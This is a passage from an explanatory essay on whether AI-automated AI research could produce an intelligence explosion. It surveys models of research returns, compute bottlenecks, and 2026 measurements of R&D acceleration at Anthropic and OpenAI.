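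| Whole brain emulation, once it works | Perhaps hours to weeks | Computing speed and testing |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | About four hours | Running the tests |

The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks. Eighty human generations of 25 years each would take 2,000 years, which fits Pearce's estimate for the route through children. One generation of people might gain more than one generation of programs. But if every couple used the new score to choose the best of ten embryos, intelligence would rise by only about 2.3 points a decade. IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably through changes such as better nutrition and schooling, and no intelligence explosion followed.

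Iterated embryo selection is repeated improvement but not recursive self-improvement, even though it fits many cycles into a few years. The embryos do not design anything, and the same scientists use the same score in every cycle. The process would become recursive only when the resulting children were old enough to invent a better method. That takes at least about 20 years, and nothing on the list shortens it. By Ord's theorem, this minimum also rules out hyperbolic growth.

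Gene editing in adults and brain implants could allow shorter rounds of improvement, but neither has yet made a healthy person substantially more intelligent. Brain emulation is the only biological route that could plausibly run as fast as software, because an emulated brain would be software rather than living tissue.

### Biology as a help to the other routes

Biology could still matter without a self-improvement loop of its own. Hsu expected more intelligent people to invent better machine learning, which would extract more from genetic data and help produce even more intelligent people. He predicted that genetic scores for intelligence would improve suddenly once researchers had about a million genomes. Researchers have since studied the DNA of more than a million people, but the improvement has been gradual. The scores explained 1% or 2% of the variation in intelligence in 2014, about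 4% in 2019 and 16.4% in 2025. This may not be a fair test of his prediction, because few of those people ever took a good intelligence test.

He also argued that AI might need better human minds. Neural networks were already near the limits of human understanding, and he found it hard to imagine systematic progress without knowing more about how they work. The worry was sensible then, but developers kept improving the networks for years without understanding them.

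A small rise in average intelligence can greatly increase the number of very intelligent people, who are the most likely to make discoveries. If everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, the share of people above 145 would roughly quadruple, from 0.14% to 0.57%. But only a small minority of births involve IVF. If one child in a hundred gained 7 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 3%, and the additional people would start doing research around mid-century.

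A comment on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* also objects that if AI reaches the human level within 15 years, a child conceived today will be too young to contribute. The original text had already argued that speeding up human enhancement by ten years could still reduce the danger from AI if that danger is 40 or 50 years away. The disagreement is mostly about how long AI will take. A long international pause in AI development would make the case for biological enhancement much stronger.

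Making people more intelligent would not necessarily make the arrival of AI safer. MIRI, the research group formerly called the Singularity Institute, noted in 2013 that a more intelligent population might be wiser and more likely to build AI safely. But it might also build AI sooner, because work on AI's capabilities is easier to divide among many people than work on its safety.

At present, AI is more likely to speed up biology than the reverse. HedWeb's *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* argues this and suggests that modern AI could "dramatically compress" a biological project that might otherwise take centuries. Better models could help identify the genetic variants that affect intelligence, design safer gene editors and trace neurons through brain scans, all of which people now do slowly. But they could not make an edited child grow up faster, and regulators would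 probably want several edited children to reach adulthood before allowing many more.

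## 2013 to 2026: models of AI research done by AI

Machines don't have to wait for a new generation to grow up, so the pace at which they improve depends mainly on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky made this the central question of his 2013 paper and called it the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI could use its intelligence to get better algorithms or faster computers for itself, much as a saver reinvests interest to earn more, and Yudkowsky asked how much more intelligence it would gain. Economists already had models of very rapid growth, but he knew of no formal model in which intelligent machines make more intelligent ones.

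He compared three answers. The first is that returns are poor, because many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each steady gain in performance. On this view, an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself improves by only log *w*. A million units of work would improve it by 6 units (in base 10). If it added those 6 units to the million and tried again, it would improve by about 6.000003. Even millions of von Neumanns would then achieve only slightly more than one von Neumann.

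The second answer is that returns are just good enough to keep growth going. This is how Yudkowsky reconstructed Robin Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed it. Intelligent people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. Hanson saw no reason for AI to change this pattern, and expected AIs to take over the economy's mental work gradually as they became cheaper. But he thought the economy might eventually double every one to twelve months, compared with about every twenty years now. Doubling every month would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether this growth would spread across the whole economy or take place inside one project.

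Yudkowsky favoured the third answer, that returns are high and arrive quickly. His main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in intelligence do not seem to have needed exponentially more selection. He admitted that this summary was greatly oversimplified. The argument uses evolutionary time to measure how hard the same gains would be for an engineer. Brains also roughly tripled in size over the whole period, so part of the improvement came from more hardware.

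Hanson's answer assumes that progress in AI will keep drawing on the whole economy, and is much weaker if one company's AI does most of the research that improves that AI. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to write down their curves of returns, so that observations could prove some of them wrong. Economists and AI researchers began to do this seriously about ten years later.

### Three loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguished three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or help to produce more chips. An intelligence explosion might come from better software alone, from better software and chip designs together, or from all three.

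The software loop is the fastest because it needs no new factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can use a better AI system for research almost as soon as it exists, while better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. They therefore concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which software improves while the stock of chips stays the same.

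Even within software, the time for one round of improvement varies greatly. Ord estimated that an AI could redesign the code around a model in seconds, but that a better method for the main training run takes months. In hardware, a successor to the machines that print the patterns on chips could take decades. The shortest rounds also change the least. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions and tools while the underlying model stays the same will probably soon run out of useful changes, so the pace of software improvement depends largely on how long it takes to make new models.

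### What *r* means

Whether the software loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The simplest model assumes that machines do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work.

Suppose *r* is 1.5. When the total effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2¹·⁵, or about 2.8, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 71% of the time. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.6, and the next doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

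Forecasters usually track doublings of efficiency instead of effort. In the standard equation of growth economics, *p* stands for the value of extra researchers and *b* for the growing difficulty of research, and Chan and colleagues define *r* as *p*/*b*. With no duplicated effort, *p* is 1 and *b* is 1/*r*. The percentage growth rate of efficiency, *A*, is then proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 − 1/*r*. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes

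2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. For *r* = 1.5 this is 0.79, and for *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months and *r* never changes.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | Never |
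| 1 | 1 | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 26 months | 29 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 20.6 months | 21.4 months |

For *r* = 1.5, the total is 6 + 4.8 + 3.8 + 3 + … months, or about 29 months. When *r* is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down. The same thousandfold gain takes 27 years at *r* = 0.7 and a little over two years at *r* = 1.5.

### Why the formula fails before infinity

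No real process would reach the infinity at 29 months. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because computation and physics limit how efficient software can become. Each doubling also takes some minimum time. In the example, the fifth doubling takes 2.4 months and the tenth about three weeks, but the largest training runs can now take three months or more.

Ord's theorem on generation times shows that such a minimum prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, but growth can still accelerate. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its own square reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead grows in steps of fixed length, adding its own square each time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Its percentage growth rate rises at every step, but it stays finite after any number of steps.

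Ord regards acceleration without an infinite point as the normal case for AI that improves itself. He assumes that some part of each round cannot shrink towards zero, which seems very safe. Such growth can happen even in a continuous model. If each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, because they learn a little from one another, efficiency grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but has no infinite point.

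### Estimates of *r*

The easiest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues used figures that suggest both had roughly tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1. But they list several other estimates of efficiency growth, and *r* changes greatly depending on which one is used.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r*, if research effort triples each year |
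|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Main training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Main training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole process | 2.1 |

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, asked how much faster AI would improve if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They estimated *r* from historical data on three fields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published in each field. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, and its range of 0.73 to 2.09 includes values at which progress would slow down. The third field has the widest range, from 0.38 to 2.71. An earlier study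 of chess programs by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho estimated *r* at 0.83.

Chan and colleagues used the average of Ho and Whitfill's three results to estimate how fast an explosion might go. They assumed that AI does all the research and that better software alone currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

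This calculation sets *p* at 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Most models set *p* at 1 or less, because colleagues tend to duplicate each other's work. If *p* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The calculation still predicts the speed-up, but its pace evidently depends on *p* as well as *r*.

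The more important assumption is that *r* would stay at its historical level after AI took over the research. Chan and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Compute grew very quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low. Economists have also tested these equations mostly where growth was a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold when the research workforce grows a hundredfold in months.

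### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The equation for *r* also ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments. AI could make research labour very plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers OpenAI's chips could run. They divided the ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that the chips can generate in a day by the half a million that an AI produces on a research task of up to eight hours. The result was 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert AI would need no more compute to run than present systems. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. But 20 million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments.

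In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. A plentiful input can make up for a scarce one if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarce input eventually limits output if it is below 1.

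Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In their first model, which measures research compute in calculations, these data give an elasticity of 2.58. This implies that clever researchers could make do with fewer calculations, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully.

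The second model uses the number of experiments instead of the number of calculations. Researchers may have to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the largest AI models to find out whether it works in them. Because the largest models kept growing, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this measure, the same observations give an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

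Values between these extremes can still allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, at an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The same formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, also gives the effect of a workforce 10,000 times as large on the same stock of chips.

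| Elasticity | Speed-up from 10,000 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, counting calculations) | About 3,200-fold | No limit |
| 0.83 (Forethought's example) | About 15-fold | About 30-fold |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's result for experiments) | None | None |

In Whitfill and Wu's framework, an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless new ideas make further ideas so much easier to find that human researchers could cause one without AI. They consider that fairly implausible. But they define an explosion as growth without limit, and a sudden 15-fold speedup in a company's research would still matter even if the limit were 30-fold.

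More efficient software does not remove the obstacle in their second model. It lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size, but it also makes the leading model effectively larger, and the experiments have to grow with it. Learning from small experiments helps only if researchers keep getting better at it. They can already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve this skill.

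Neither elasticity is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A wrong ratio would affect the elasticities only if the true ratio varied. The second model is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments a company had the compute to run never changed. Which of the contradictory results is right therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models, which these data cannot show.

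Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tried to allow for such uncertainties by running many simulations with compute held constant. In the first year after AI takes over the research, overall AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace, and possibly more than ten times. A thirtyfold speed-up would require a major change in how AI works. Software accounts for about half of recent progress in these simulations, so a threefold speed-up with no new chips requires software to improve six times as fast. The result depends on a large initial speed-up when AI takes over, and on returns high enough to keep progress from slowing soon afterwards.

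### Data, training time and stubborn tasks

Chan and colleagues examined three other obstacles, the first of which is data. After 2028, the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, and people may be unable to give useful demonstrations to systems better than themselves. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research also offers quick feedback, since an agent can change a training method and see whether the model improves. In biology, an AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

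The second obstacle is training time. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast. If a training run still took three months, each new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. Developers could shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training faster. Nobody has direct evidence of how much either method can help.

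The third obstacle is work that AI cannot do. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model of software and hardware in which an explosion can happen even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as AI takes over the others quickly enough. They found no data on which research tasks will resist automation longest or how much those tasks would slow the rest. They judged the evidence mixed but consistent with an explosion. Their case depends on these obstacles all staying weak at the same time, and there is little data on most of them.

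### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models track the number of AI researchers but not their abilities. Ord said that such a model describes an explosion of labour, since the AI becomes cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He considered the model a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI workforce to make the systems more intelligent. Even unlimited efficiency might not be enough for tasks where no computer can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

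Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected to the idea that more researchers can always make up for less ability. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. He proved that, in his model, a software-driven explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

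If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn new tasks, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90% of the tasks instantly and every task were strictly necessary, research could go only ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's argument about slow steps. In Tadepalli's central case, some tasks can partly substitute for others, which raises the limit to about 370 times the original speed. The limit rises further only when AI learns more of the remaining tasks.

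If only the AI's capability improves, compute becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a company's chips can run as many AI researchers as it has human ones. Teaching the AI new tasks lets the company use those AI researchers on more of the work but doesn't add more of them, so research output can at most double, however many tasks the AI learns.

Tadepalli calculated a version of *r* for each kind of progress, with a threshold of 1 in both cases. For efficiency, he combined several estimates and concluded that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The number of staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by the logarithm of the second gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

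Capability was harder to measure because there is no public list of the research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. He then looked at how long people took to do 96 of METR's tasks. If research work follows the same pattern, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

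Both central estimates are above 1, but neither is certain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for six uncertain inputs. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of them and the capability return in 85%. In 49%, both were above 1, so an explosion followed. He stressed that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

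This result depends mostly on the growth rate of efficiency, for which Tadepalli used a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. An explosion never happened in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The overall figure is 49% mostly because the best guess for one poorly known number lies almost exactly on the threshold. At his central estimates, reducing the efficiency return by only 6% would prevent an explosion.

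The capability estimate may be less reliable than its wide margin suggests. It assumes that an AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, and that the pattern in METR's tasks continues to much longer ones. Those tasks take people at most 16 hours, while a research project can last months. Tadepalli also left out the compute needed for experiments, so his model could predict an explosion in a case where Whitfill and Wu's second model rules one out. His model could also fail to predict an explosion that is possible, because an AI that became better than any person at choosing what to study would count only as a gain in efficiency.

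### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a condition that someone could check before AI does all the research. They modelled a feedback loop in which more research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Multiplying the strengths of these three effects shows whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips.

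They assumed the first link has a strength of 1, so that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the second link, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

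Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with recent data. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, a compound gain of 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required them to be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought even the fourfold figure was probably too high, and concluded that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

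This conclusion depends heavily on the strength of the first link. If it were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a real gain of 9% would be enough. Their estimate is not fully comparable with the one used above, because they measured effort only by the number of people. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to add more to research than earlier ones did, since a model that can barely write code helps its developers very little.

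Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if the AI eliminated the compute needed for that part, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then slow again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The acceleration would continue only if the AI learned to improve the other part.

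The acceleration might also be narrow. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at running a business or treating patients. Those abilities may depend on data that are much harder to collect. Software and mathematics could then advance very quickly while most of the economy changed slowly. A narrow system might still discover a general method, such as a way of learning from far fewer examples, that quickly improved everything else.

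All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but a company with better AI can earn more, attract more investment and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues showed that the contributions of such loops add up, so a software loop too weak to pass the threshold alone could still help sustain an acceleration. Extra chips would arrive more slowly than new software, because companies have to manufacture them and build data centres to hold them.

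To apply the full condition, an outsider would need to know how much of each company's research budget goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found rough estimates for the first two but no published data on the third.

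## 2026: what measurements at AI companies show

In August 2026 Anthropic let an outside team from METR see some of the internal figures that such models need. Over eleven weeks the team examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself also published measurements in the second half of the year.

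### A faster pace and an accelerating one

Doubling a company's pace of progress does not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI assistant makes a company progress twice as fast. If the assistant never improves, the company at first makes two years' worth of progress each year, then gradually less as the remaining discoveries get harder. The pace rises again only if the research improves the assistant enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. With a fixed stock of chips and fully automated research, this requires *r* to be above 1.

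The table shows the total progress in three such cases, counted in years of progress at the old pace.

| Years since the speed-up | The gain fades by half each year | The pace doubles once and stays there | The pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 8 | 30 |

Steady exponential growth, a one-time speed-up and an intelligence explosion are identical after one year, but they would later produce different lines on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of efficiency adds roughly the same number of points to the index, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A one-time speed-up would bend the line once, after which it would run straight. In an intelligence explosion, the line would keep getting steeper.

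### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and included models the company had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

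When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the actual acceleration would be smaller than the measured one.

Including unreleased models affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that, judging by the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thought the internal models ruled this out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points quite well. On that reading, progress still accelerated, but by less, and part of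 the year's gain came from a single step that Anthropic may not be able to repeat.

METR's estimate compares two average rates, so it cannot show whether the pace was still rising in October. It also covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. AI research includes many such tasks, but it also involves choosing what to work on, which is not well specified.

METR tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, although they thought causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

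Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment, so there is no particular reason to think that Anthropic dictated them. But the 80% is an informed guess by people who saw the data. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

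### Whether Anthropic was catching up

AI agents almost certainly did not cause an earlier acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the original index, found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures around when reasoning models appeared. Developers had begun to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, and to let models work longer on each answer. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools.

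*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a running collection of comments by a pseudonymous writer on AI, uses this history to question METR's explanation. It argues that the acceleration of 2024 happened almost entirely at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no acceleration that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. If reinforcement learning had doubled the pace in 2024 and coding agents had then doubled it again, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may have got its gain from reinforcement learning later.

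This is a serious alternative because it explains the timing without a new cause. If it is right, Anthropic's line should run roughly straight after its bend, as OpenAI's did, whereas a self-sustaining process should bend it upwards again. METR's staff had seen Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and still thought that AI was causing most of the current speed-up, but their reasons are redacted.

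### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would require of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. AI improves through better software and through more compute for training. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. To allow for causes other than AI, Cotra used a range of two to three.
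2. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour becomes more plentiful, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, AI has to help even more than it did at the start, so she settled on roughly ten times.

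She stressed how large that gain is. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, so the gain is more like giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) reviewed a report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

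The second step assumes that experimental compute did not speed up along with labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that it probably did, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. He used a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

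Tripling the pace of software progress would require 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stayed the same, but only three times as much of each if both rose together. After counting the extra compute, Tadepalli concluded that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration.

His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since training a new model and testing ideas for it use separate compute budgets. But it rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and only the company's accounts could show what it did. The difference matters for the strength of the loop because AI can write more experiments within days, but running them requires paying for chips.

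### More code and more results

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this implies coding agents alone had made the company's researchers more than twice as fast, though he noted that some colleagues disagreed. In the simplest model, coding and all other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, so eight times as much code makes research √8, or about 2.8, times as fast.

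The result depends on that partial replacement. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking, and thinking had taken half of the researchers' time, they could at most have doubled their code output. So an eightfold rise shows that they now use code more freely, perhaps running a quick test where they once would have thought a problem through. One person who responded to Kwa described the same pattern in product development, where staff could test many more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

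In a study of ordinary software that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang similarly found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relation held at Anthropic, eight times the code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work.

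That last figure is only an illustration, because an AI company does not release its research the way a developer releases an app. A failed experiment can still be useful, and a faster training program helps even if nobody outside the company downloads it. But the study is a good reason to distrust any measure of self-improvement that counts code, because the amount of code would soar in an intelligence explosion but also if agents wrote a lot of code that made little difference.

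### What Claude led, and what Anthropic expected

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% early in the year. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may apply the same standard as Claude for what counts as leading a piece of work.

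If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to have doubled, AI must also have made people much faster at the work they still led, which is likely, but the 26% doesn't measure it. The direction of the trend is more informative, because the share should level off, perhaps well below 100%, if some tasks resist automation. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and got Claude leading the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Full automation would remove the human delays, but whether progress then kept accelerating would still depend on *r*.

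Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the threshold requires that the company observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than, for example, faster growth in compute.

Anthropic's public statements moved towards that threshold over about three months. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the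 company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had met it, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that the threshold had been passed.

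The announcement is therefore a forecast. It deserves some weight because the people who made it could see evidence that everyone else lacked, but it adds no new observation to METR's. A company could also meet the threshold by doubling its pace once and never speeding up again.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published a very different measurement, the perplexity of its models in pretraining. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how poorly it predicts what comes next, on average, and perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of equally likely options. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as somebody guessing a coin toss. Jakub Pachocki released the company's perplexity record in "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post of 22 November. He accepted that it would show competitors where OpenAI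 stood, but thought that developers urgently needed shared safety measures (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI tested on the same set of code from its own codebase. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

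The line got much steeper, which ordinary growth in compute would not have caused. Avoidable error falls only as a power of training compute, so the line should have slowly flattened even as budgets grew exponentially. In an intelligence explosion, it might steepen several times before approaching the minimum error set by the unpredictability of the code itself.

A backlog could also produce one steep stretch. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, very close to where the line bends, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used the larger computers it already had. The earlier stall would also exaggerate the ratio by making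 the old line unusually flat. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the steep stretch should end once OpenAI has worked through the backlog, probably within a few models.

Better training data may have contributed too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public methods and public data collections of 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their budgets were tiny compared with OpenAI's, so the proportions may not hold at larger scales. But if a company collected much more good code, its models' loss on code would fall quickly, even if its methods had hardly changed.

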